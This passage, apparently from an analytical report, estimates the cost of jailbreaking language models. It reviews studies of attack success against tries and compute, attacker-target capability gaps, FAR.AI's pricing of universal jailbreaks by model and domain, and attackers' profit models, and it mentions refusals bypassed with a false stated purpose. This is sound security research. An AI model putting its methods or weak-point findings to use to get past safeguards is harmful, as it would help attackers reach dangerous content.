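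Biroli attributes the fast curve to the length of the list. Any finite list has one hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average depends on that request alone. A single request follows the simple formula, so the average appears to switch to the fast curve. The switch came earlier when Biroli drew smaller lists from his data and later with longer lists, as his explanation predicts.

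This is a serious objection to reading the fast curve as a property of the model. Attack text may still make a difference, because Biroli changed his inputs at random and did not test the purpose-built text that produced the fast curve in the other study. If every request had a minimum chance of success, the attack would speed up whatever the length of the list. Neither study establishes whether requests outside its own list have such a minimum.

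The dispute matters because a tester who extrapolates from a small number of tries using the wrong curve could badly misjudge what a patient attacker would achieve. Biroli fitted curves to the first 100 tries and used them to predict how many requests would still have failed after 10,000. The power law was off by a factor of about 1.4 to 20, depending on the judge and model, while his own curve came within about 25%.

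With stricter judges, as many as 43 of the 400 requests had no successful jailbreak after 10,000 tries each. At the example price of $0.02 a try, an attacker would have spent $200 on each of those 43 requests, or $8,600 in total, without a success. The next try might still succeed, and a different kind of attack might work at once.

### What more computation buys

Attacks are hard to compare by number of tries, because one try might be a random change of wording and another might take several calls to a large model. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) counts arithmetic operations instead, including those done by the target and any attacking model. It covers four kinds of automated attack, run on 200 harmful requests, mainly against Llama-3.1-8B.

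GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how seriously it broke the safety rules. The researchers call the average of these scores an attack success rate, but it measures how serious the violations were, not the share of attempts or requests that succeeded. GPT-5 also gave each answer a separate relevance score, from 0 to 10, for how closely it matched the requested content.

All four attacks improved quickly and then levelled off. Their scores fit the curve

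score = a + b(1 − e^(−cB))

where B is the computation spent, a is the score at the start, a + b is the ceiling, and c sets how fast the attack approaches it. The last column of the table gives the computation needed for 95% of the possible gain in the violation score.

| How the software searches | Violation score at start | Violation ceiling | Relevance ceiling | Trillion operations for 95% of the gain |
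|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the request | 9.11 | 9.80 | 3.86 | 6,012 |
| Random changes to the text | 3.79 | 8.83 | 5.38 | 5,715 |
| Repeated mutation and selection | 7.17 | 8.92 | 3.00 | 12,307 |
| Calculation from the target's internal values | 3.19 | 5.16 | 1.46 | 13,923 |

Six thousand trillion operations is a small amount of computation. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), an 8-billion-parameter model would use that much on about 375,000 tokens, or roughly three novels' worth of text. Beyond that point, more computation helps almost not at all, and the attacker has to find a different method. The rewriting attack began so close to its ceiling that extra computation hardly helped.

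The rewriting attack scored close to the maximum for breaking the rules but never above 4 out of 10 for relevance, meaning how well the response gave the attacker the content they had asked for. Random changes reached the highest relevance score, probably because they leave the meaning of the request intact. Misinformation was generally the easiest type of content to obtain.

Wang and colleagues tested only small open-weight models, mostly in English and without long conversations or tools. The curves had a similar shape on other models of similar size, but their starting points and ceilings could differ a good deal between model families. A commercial service with classifiers in front of the model would probably have different ceilings too.

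### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker who automates the invention of jailbreaks also has to choose a model to do it. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models, with 29 targets. They first trained the attacking models not to refuse, since without this training models usually decline to help with a jailbreak. They used 50 harmful requests, four attack methods and up to 25 tries per request, and took the best result for each pair.

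The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Attackers' success rates rose almost linearly with their exam scores. Targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak, and success fell steeply once the target outscored the attacker.

The researchers define the capability gap as logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points represent a bigger difference in ability. Their median curve is then

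logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target have the same score, the curve gives a success rate of about 31% within the allowed tries. An attacker scoring 62%, about as good as the strongest one in the study, would succeed on roughly 68% of requests against a target scoring 40%, but only about 9% against one scoring 80%.

An attacker who already has a model with no refusals that is as capable as the target can often just ask that model for what they want. They need a jailbreak most when the target is much more capable than their own model, but that is also when their model is least likely to find one. Even an attacker with the better model still has a reason to use it to jailbreak a weak support bot if the bot has access to something the attacker lacks, such as a company's customer records.

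The gap between attacker and target also changes when the target stays the same, because a new open-weight model gives attackers a better tool against every service already running. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend testing deployed systems again after each substantially stronger release. Passing a test last year is weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker using this year's model.

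Four early Llama models resisted jailbreaking much better than their exam scores would predict. The researchers suspect unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless questions. A developer can evidently make a model more resistant than others with similar exam scores, though perhaps also less useful.

They also predict that human testers will become less effective as models pass them in ability, a forecast that assigns a person an exam score of 89.8%. This forecast is less certain than the measurements behind it. An exam score is an odd measure of human cunning, and they found that an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores on social-science questions than on scientific and technical ones. They suggest that psychological insight and persuasion may be what matters. They also acknowledge that a weaker model trained specifically for jailbreaking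 could do better than the curve predicts, although such models have often worked poorly against targets newer than those they trained on.

### What the attacker still has to supply

Every attempt against a commercial model requires an account, which the developer can slow down or close. The $2 in the example pays only for the calls. An attacker can practise privately on an open-weight model, but what works there may not work on the real target, so some of the attempts and all use of the finished jailbreak happen where the developer can see them.

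Automation can make detection more likely. A program that fails a hundred times in an hour leaves a much clearer trail in the logs than a person who fails a hundred times over a month. The attacker can slow the program down, which takes longer but adds hardly any labour. Detection also depends on the kind of attack. In tests by Wang and colleagues, random changes produced unnatural text that a filter might catch, while rewriting by a language model produced fluent text. They measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2, a small, old language model, so the result covers only one way of catching an attack. Their cost figures leave out rate limits and the defender's monitoring.

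The attacker also has to know whether an answer is any good. Judge models look only for signs of harmful content, and they make many mistakes even at that. Biroli had people check a sample of answers without knowing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of a small Qwen model's answers that one judge had flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. An attacker who relied on the first judge would still have to do much of the work by hand, reading about seven flagged answers to find one real success. At five minutes per answer and $40 an hour, the reading would cost about $24, twelve times the computing bill in the example.

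A better judge costs money too. Gautam and colleagues had three models vote on every answer, and 54% to 72% of their spending went to judging.

The choice of judge can also make mere repetition look like a powerful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent the same harmful requests unchanged. This seemed to succeed on 100% of requests when the check only looked for refusal phrases, on 50% when a model judged the answers, and on about 42% in an informal review by people. Some of the extra successes may have been incoherent text that got past the check. But 42% is still a lot for an attack that requires no invention, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

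Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, but this effect has faded in stronger models. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported a loss of accuracy in tests on harmless subjects, such as mathematics, where the researchers could check the results. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The most capable of them, Opus 4.6, lost very little accuracy under nearly all of the attacks when it had the most time to think. The 2026 tests used harmless biology questions and a single family of models, so the loss could be larger for other tasks, but developers can't count on it as a safeguard.

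Even an accurate model is sometimes wrong, and how much an error harms the attacker depends on what they asked for. A fraudster can read a phishing email and tell whether it is good enough. Someone who asks for a dangerous laboratory procedure may be unable to check it without training and equipment, and a mistake could ruin months of work. Code for breaking into a computer is much easier to check, because the attacker can run it on a test machine to see whether it works, and can automate that test.

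## Measuring the price of a reusable jailbreak

An attacker who needs a single answer can stop at the first success, but one who wants to reuse a jailbreak has to keep testing, because one success is weak evidence that it will work on the next request. The price of a reusable jailbreak is therefore the cost of finding a candidate plus the cost of making sure it's reliable.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the price of a reusable jailbreak for four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ranks the models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain.

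### The test

The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, explosives, radiological and nuclear, and cyber. Half are for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and two outside specialists rated each of these. No outside specialist reviewed the other half, which are explicit about their harmful purpose. The specialists agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests, which overlap more with legitimate industrial work.

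The attacks came from a kit of 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced human tester assembled another 500, favouring building blocks that had worked well before, but did not tune the combinations to any particular model or domain.

Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 calls per model, so the team tested in three stages. It scored each domain separately, so a combination could drop out in biology and continue in cyber. The team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 4. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests in that domain and kept those that succeeded on at least 12. It then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those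 that succeeded on at least 54 as universal. The first stage took 60,000 calls per model, and after that the team spent money only on promising combinations.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged every answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it covered. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success, which is a much stricter standard than looking for refusal phrases.

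The team also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. A buyer who tested only plain requests would have seen all four models refuse nearly every one.

### The cost formula

FAR.AI's formula describes an attacker who takes combinations from the random pool one at a time. The attacker screens each candidate with a few calls, runs many more on those that look promising, and stops at the first one that proves universal. In words, the formula is:

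expected cost = price per call × calls per candidate × candidates per success × duplicate factor

Suppose a call costs $0.05, the attacker screens each candidate with 8 calls, and 5% of candidates go on to a full test of 103 calls. Suppose one candidate in 200 is universal and the duplicate factor is 2. The 8 and the 103 are FAR.AI's settings, and the other numbers are invented.

The price per call depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for it. If the developer halves its prices, the jailbreak costs half as much, even though the safeguards are no weaker.

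The number of calls per candidate is an average over the many that fail the screen and the few that pass it. The attacker can reuse the 8 screening results in the full test, so a candidate that passes needs only 95 more calls:

calls per candidate = 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75

At $0.05 each, those calls cost about $0.64 per candidate. With one success per 200 candidates, the attacker spends $127.50 on average to find a universal jailbreak.

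The duplicate factor then raises this figure to allow for successes that are variations on one idea. The researchers measure how similar two candidates are by the share of building blocks they have in common, leaving out any that every candidate contains. If the successful candidates have nothing in common, the factor is 1. If there are ten and they are all identical, it is 10. A fairly small overlap is enough to double the price: ten equally reliable successes that share 11% of their building blocks, averaged over all pairs, give a factor of 2. The total is then

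$0.05 × 12.75 × 200 × 2 = $255

The duplicate factor is the hardest term to justify. If ten candidates in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who picks at random has a 1% chance of picking a working one, whether or not the ten are alike. Timm and colleagues argue that ten near-copies are really one weakness, so a model with ten different weaknesses is more exposed. That's true once a developer starts repairing weaknesses, because one repair may stop all ten copies. But an attacker who needs only one jailbreak today would pay $127.50 in this example, not $255.

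### Why confirmation takes 103 calls

A short test can't separate a reliable jailbreak from a lucky one. A technique that works on 60% of requests has about a 32% chance of meeting the 75% threshold in 8 calls, which takes at least 6 successes. An attacker who relied on an 8-call test would therefore often end up with a jailbreak whose true success rate is below the threshold. With 103 calls, the same technique has only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 75%.

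The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and at least an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. For a threshold τ (tau) and a margin δ (delta), the number of calls is

K = ((1.645 × √(τ(1 − τ)) + 0.842 × √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ)²

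The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With τ = 0.75 and δ = 0.10, K is 102.6, rounded up to 103. The margin δ matters most, because K grows roughly with 1/δ². Across the margins the researchers tried, K ranged from 21 to 441, and the estimated price rose roughly in line with K.

Timm and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 60% to 90% lowered the estimated cost, even though fewer candidates passed. Results close to 100% vary less, so they take fewer calls to confirm. At a threshold of 90%, the same formula gives 25 calls instead of 103. When two studies use different thresholds, the model with the higher price is therefore not necessarily harder to jailbreak.

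Screening makes the search cheap. If the attacker in the example ran all 103 calls on every candidate, the search would cost $2,060, about eight times as much as with screening. The screen rarely rejects a useful jailbreak. One that works 75% of the time fails to get 4 successes in 8 calls only about 3% of the time. A candidate that works 20% of the time passes the screen about 6% of the time, and the attacker then pays for 95 more calls to reject it.

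The screen can also be too long. FAR.AI's estimates were lowest with one to five screening calls and rose again with longer screens, because the attacker then spent too much on candidates that would fail anyway.

### What the four models cost to jailbreak

The random search found universal jailbreaks for two of the four models, and the human tester's combinations found many more for the same two.

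| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found, all domains | Expected cost of a first cyber jailbreak | The same without screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $206 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $581 | about $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200, if one exists | over $14,200, if one exists |
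| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200, if one exists | over $14,200, if one exists |

The average cost per jailbreak found is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total search cost of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak can't spread the total over 63 jailbreaks, so the expected cost of a first jailbreak, which comes from the formula, is a better guide to what that attacker would pay. At $206, discovery costs about $2 per question if the attacker asks 100 questions.

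The choice of measure changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. But cyber has the highest expected cost of a first jailbreak among the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206, compared with $164 for explosives, $136 for radiological and nuclear, and $102 for chemical. Many near-duplicates among the cyber jailbreaks could explain this, because they lower the average cost but raise the duplicate factor. Cyber also has the highest expected cost among Gemini's four weak domains, where the estimates start at $307.

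The full report doesn't support the launch post's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The $58 average includes any jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain, and the report records no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro from either pool.

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But they did best in the same places as the random attacks, so the expert seems to have made better use of known weaknesses rather than found new kinds. A developer could find most of the same weaknesses with the cheap random search.

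Blocking requests before they reach the model may explain part of the pattern. When the team sent the plain cyber requests, OpenAI's service blocked 81% of the technical ones and 94% of the openly harmful ones before GPT-5.6 Sol produced any text. Anthropic's service blocked all of them, while Grok's and Gemini's blocked none. In biology, where neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak, their services blocked between 81% and 100%. But GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks on chemical requests, where its service blocked fewer than 3%, so a model can resist these attacks even when its service blocks few requests.

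Anthropic's service correctly blocked all 360 plain requests, which were harmful. But the formula does not penalize a safeguard for blocking harmless requests, so a service that refused every request would get the best possible score.

### What the $14,200 means

Failed attempts can limit how common universal jailbreaks are likely to be among attacks of the same kind, but no number of failures can prove that a model has none. If one random combination in 334 were universal, 1,000 independent combinations would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is at most one in 334. The lower bound of $14,200 uses this share in place of an observed success rate.

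The bound applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks. An attacker with a different method could pay far less. The bound is also on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could succeed on the first candidate. FAR.AI warns in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests does not certify a model as secure.

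The figure is $14,200 both for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who runs the full 103 calls on every candidate. The report does not explain why. By FAR.AI's formula, screening should make a fruitless search much cheaper, because nearly every candidate would fail after 8 calls. If $14,200 is the price at 103 calls per candidate, the bound for an attacker who screens could be as low as about $1,100.

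On that reading the two strong models would still rank first, but the gap would be smaller. Prices vary "over a hundredfold" if one compares $14,200 with Grok's $58, but that comparison mixes the two cost measures. The gap in expected cyber costs between Grok and the stronger models is at least 69-fold with the published bound and about fivefold with the lower one. The counts of expert jailbreaks, 385 and 231 compared with none, are stronger evidence of a large difference because they don't depend on the cost formula.

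### How far to trust the prices

FAR.AI priced the attack for someone who already has its toolkit. The price therefore leaves out the fixed cost of discovery described earlier, which covers collecting the building blocks, adapting them and writing the software that combines them. It is based on what the target model's developer charges, so it also seems to leave out the judge, which was a large expense for Gautam and colleagues. It does not allow for closed accounts either. An attacker with a similar toolkit would pay about $206, but one starting from nothing would pay more, perhaps many times more. For anyone without the toolkit, Timm and colleagues present the figures as a comparison of difficulty, not as an absolute price.

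Excluding adaptive attacks has the opposite effect. FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance, including any follow-up messages, and left out methods that revise the attack based on the target's replies and try again. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave acknowledges that this was not the hardest possible test. The report says adaptive attacks were excluded because of cost, since searching against a live target is affordable for a few requests but not for 1,500 combinations across hundreds of requests.

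Attackers who adapt can find jailbreaks that a fixed list of attacks misses. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model that it also tested, while the UK AI Security Institute found one in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI says it has dealt with that weakness, so the two teams may not have tested the same configuration. Adaptation can also change how models rank, as it did in Cisco's multi-turn tests. FAR.AI's zeros are good evidence that two developers have blocked a large family of well-known attacks, but we can infer little from them about an attacker who can improvise.

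The models' reasoning settings may have inflated some prices. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but an attacker can choose a lower level if the service offers one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium in the first stage, so the settings did not give them an unfair advantage.

The judge's mistakes mostly make the models look safer than they are. Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated judge had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In cyber, where the judge missed 11.4% of successes, the technique would have to work on about 85% of requests.

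In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average and would usually fail the test. This casts some doubt on the finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no biological jailbreaks. The judge's errors can't fully explain that finding, because the same testing found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The judge also probably misses more borderline answers than complete ones, and an effective jailbreak produces more complete answers. The 33% comes from only 60 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

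The judge and the labellers looked for specific, relevant and usable detail but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident answer with a serious error could pass. A universal jailbreak in this study reliably gets the model to try to help, but that doesn't show how useful the help is to an attacker.

Most of these problems affect all four models in much the same way, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the screen, the threshold and other settings, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Call prices and the amount of text account for little of the difference between those two. The random search cost only about a third more for Gemini than for Grok, but found fewer than a third as many universal jailbreaks.

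The prices also go out of date as developers release new models, and a newer model is not always harder to jailbreak. The ten biological jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many jailbreaks as its predecessor, or more, in each of the other four domains. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with every major release. Its July results cover none of the newer models in Gray Swan's December tracker, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the July prices may not apply to them. The tracker doesn't give a price per jailbreak, but iAfrica reports that it showed safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure. FAR.AI's fixed attacks would not reveal that weakness.

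### Counting computation instead of dollars

Dollar prices change whenever a developer changes its rates. Cryptographers avoid this by measuring the work needed to break a code, which they call the work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks. It counts arithmetic operations, as Wang and colleagues did, and includes the judge's operations in the total.

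The researchers gave each attack up to ten tries per request. After each try, they recorded the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded, which they treat as the risk, and the average computation used per request. They plotted risk against computation and summarised the curve by the amount of computation at which the attack had succeeded on half of the requests, which they call "compute to 50% risk".

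The table gives that figure for six open-weight models, in trillions of operations per request. "Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the 200 requests within ten tries.

| Target model | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by a language model | Calculation from the target's internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
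| Tulu 3, after learning from example answers | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, after all its training | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

With ready-made templates, jailbreaking the larger Qwen2.5 model takes 2.8 times as much computation as jailbreaking the smaller one. The difference is 20-fold with the method that uses the most computation, but a sensible attacker uses the one that works with the least. A larger model also uses more operations for every word, so much of the 2.8-fold increase may have nothing to do with better safeguards. Within ten tries, the template attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model and 99% of requests to the smaller one.

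The two Tulu rows show one model at two stages of training, and the finished version is easier to jailbreak. Ready-made templates needed half as much computation against it as against the earlier version, which had only learned from example answers. The researchers suspect that the later training rewarded other qualities at the expense of refusals. A developer that tests an earlier version could overestimate the safety of the one it releases.

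Extra safety training also had mixed results. It increased the computation needed to jailbreak Qwen3 somewhat for the two methods that required less of it, but made the model less resistant to the third. In the version with the extra training, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst. A model's overall average can therefore hide weak protection against cybercrime, the category most relevant to a security team.

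The researchers also developed attack text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used it on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed commercial model. The text worked on 15% of requests within ten tries. Most of these successes came in the first few tries, and then the curve flattened, much like the curves Wang and colleagues found.

Testing 200 requests with one of the two cheaper methods took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics processor. If renting one costs $1 an hour, that is at most half a cent per request. That figure isn't comparable with FAR.AI's $206, because Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the cost of getting individual requests answered and did not test whether one technique could be reused across a domain.

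Outsiders also can't apply this measure to a commercial model whose size the developer keeps secret, because they can't count its operations. The study tested no closed models. The measure also gives an hour of computing on the attacker's own machine the same weight as an hour of suspicious calls to a monitored service, though the calls are far riskier for the attacker.

### Counting strategies until the first success

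A third way to measure resistance is to count how many different strategies an attacker has to try. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, did this for AI agents that use tools. Their software planned a strategy for getting an agent to carry out a harmful task and pursued it for up to ten messages. If that failed, it started again with a new strategy, up to a limit of ten. The test used 44 harmful tasks, each in four versions.

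The method comes from medical statistics, which uses it to measure how long patients survive after a treatment. Here the number of strategies tried replaces time, with the first jailbreak in place of death. If an agent resists all ten strategies, the researchers record only that it lasted at least ten. An eleventh might have worked, so the result doesn't show that the agent is permanently safe.

The main result is a discovery curve. D(s) is the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded by strategy number s. To reduce the curve to a single number, the researchers add up its values:

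restricted mean jailbreak discovery = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Suppose two agents each fail on half of the tasks by the tenth strategy, so their attack success rates are both 50%. If the first agent's failures all happen on the first strategy, its score is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the second agent's all happen on the tenth, its score is 0.5. A higher score means the attacker succeeds sooner, which the success rate doesn't show.

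Of the five target models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next failed soonest, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, taking the highest score from any strategy. Going from five strategies to ten raised that score by only 3 to 5 percentage points for every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 28.0% to 32.3%. An attacker who has failed five times can therefore expect only modest gains from five more strategies of the same kind, at least if the software that invents them doesn't improve.

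The same approach can test whether a condition such as language speeds up the attack. Talokar and colleagues compared seven languages by the chance that the next strategy succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. They found no consistent effect for these agents, although earlier research on chatbots had found that less widely used languages made jailbreaks easier. Urdu made Gemini 3 Flash easier to jailbreak than English did, while Telugu made Qwen3-Next harder, apparently because the agent used its tools less well in Telugu and didn't finish the harmful task.

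This study's judges were also more reliable than FAR.AI's. When people checked a sample, they found that the judge that decided whether each step of a task was complete missed about 6% of real successes. But the tasks differed, and it may be easier to tell whether an agent has sent a message than whether a technical answer contains enough dangerous detail.

Strategies vary in how much money and time they take, since one might succeed in four messages and another might fail after ten. At the earlier example price of $0.05 a call, ten strategies of up to ten messages each would cost at most $5 in calls to the target, so the money hardly matters. The number of strategies tried is more useful to a defender who watches for repeated attempts. If reviewers reliably close an account after three failed strategies, D(3) gives the share of tasks on which an attacker with one account would succeed before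 losing it.

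## When a jailbreak is worth its cost to the attacker

Whether an attacker would pay for a jailbreak depends on its price, how much they can earn with the model's help, what the rest of the attack costs, and whether another tool would do the job for less.

### The attacker's profit

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple equation for attackers who want money:

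value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit is a piece of code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw in software. If the attacker also needs a jailbroken model, it helps to list the costs separately:

profit = n × v − (J + R + q × L)

In this version, n is the number of victims and v is the average amount the attacker takes from each. J is the cost of the jailbreak, and R is the cost of the rest of the operation, such as choosing targets, renting servers and collecting the money. The chance of the attacker getting caught is q, and L is the resulting loss, which could range from a closed account to a prison sentence.

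Carlini and colleagues use their equation to explain why criminals mostly attack popular software. A flaw in a program with 10 million users gives an attacker a thousand times as many potential victims as a flaw in one with 10,000 users, but it doesn't take a thousand times as much work to find. They estimate that even an attacker who spends only $1,000 up front needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect a profit. Less popular programs probably contain many flaws that are easy to find, because neither criminals nor security researchers have had much reason to look for them. If a language model could search these programs cheaply enough, they would become worth attacking.

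A model could also increase the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim alike, because studying each one would take too much of the criminal's time. A model can read a victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A cheap model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, but cost $60 to $100 to run instead of $1.50. A more capable model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

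The researchers tested their claim about small programs on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 54 of them as possibly vulnerable, at a cost of $270. They checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19, including three serious flaws. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that such a search would be profitable for a criminal at 2025 prices.

Human checking may have cost more than computing. If each check took half an hour at $40 an hour, the checking cost $1,080, four times the model's bill. Cheaper models would not reduce that cost until they could check their own findings. In 2025 they also struggled to find new flaws in popular software, but they have since improved. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that the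 company believes the attacker developed with AI.

A cheap jailbreak makes little difference to an attacker's costs unless getting past the safeguards was the expensive step. Carlini and colleagues met refusals when they asked a model to extract personal data from nearly 84,000 scanned pages, but a simple false explanation of their purpose was enough for all but 1,067 of them. They didn't think the rest were worth a better jailbreak, so an automated search for one would have saved them almost nothing.

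### When a cheaper bypass changes the decision

Suppose automation cuts the cost of a jailbreak from $300 to $3. An attacker wants to break into one large company. The attack has a 10% chance of bringing in $500,000, so it brings in $50,000 on average. Apart from the jailbreak, the operation costs $20,000, and the expected cost of getting caught is $5,000.

Another attacker plans to defraud 1,000 small shops of $50 each on average. Apart from jailbreaks, the operation costs $10 per shop, and the expected cost of getting caught is $5 per shop. That leaves $35 per shop for jailbreaks and profit.

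| Attack | Profit if a jailbreak costs $300 | Profit if it costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
| One large company | $24,700 | $24,997 |
| 1,000 shops, one jailbreak works on all of them | $34,700 | $34,997 |
| 1,000 shops, a new jailbreak after every five | −$25,000 | $34,400 |
| 1,000 shops, a new jailbreak for each | −$265,000 | $32,000 |

At the lower price, the attacker with the large target makes about 1% more, but would have gone ahead at either price. The lower price also makes little difference to the fraudster if one jailbreak works on every shop, because $300 spread over 1,000 shops is 30 cents per shop.

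The lower price matters most when the fraudster has to keep buying new jailbreaks. A $300 jailbreak has to work on nine shops to pay for itself, while a $3 jailbreak has to work on only one. A developer who repairs weaknesses quickly can therefore make the fraud unprofitable at the old price but not at the new one. The shops' defences can have the same effect, because a jailbreak that works on one shop's chatbot may fail on the next if its instructions and filters are different.

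Carlini and colleagues' argument about small targets applies to jailbreaks only if the fraud would be profitable without the cost of the bypass and the attacker has to pay for the bypass often. If the rest of the operation cost $60 per shop, a free jailbreak would not make the fraud worthwhile.

### What else the attacker could use

An attacker who can't jailbreak the best model at a reasonable price still has other options.

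| Substitute | What it saves the attacker | What the attacker still faces |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker or less protected commercial model | Much of the search for a jailbreak | Account checks and log review, and perhaps worse answers |
| An open-weight model | The developer's account checks, classifiers and log review | The cost of hardware and of removing refusals, and often a less capable model |
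| A criminal service | The search for a jailbreak and the need for an account | The seller's price, and a seller who may be lying about the product |
| A stolen account | The account check, and usually the bill | Refusals and classifiers, and an owner who may notice |

An attacker can remove the refusals from an open-weight model without damaging it much. *The Jailbreak Tax* compared several ways of getting past refusals on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Further training to undo the refusals largely preserved the models' accuracy, while some jailbreaks badly reduced it. The main disadvantage for an attacker who uses this method is that the open-weight model is less capable than the best commercial one.

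A criminal service advertised as an independent model may rely on jailbroken commercial models. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox did this. The seller of such a service can spread the cost of one jailbreak over many customers, but a developer could cut them all off at once by fixing the flaw it exploits.

Criminals can also buy a finished product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. The buyers needed neither a jailbreak nor a model.

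A stolen account replaces a jailbreak only if its owner has permission to make requests that the developer blocks for other users, so some attackers will need both.

The cheapest adequate substitute limits what a jailbreak is worth. A rational attacker would pay no more than

highest worthwhile price = extra earnings from the better model + cost of the substitute

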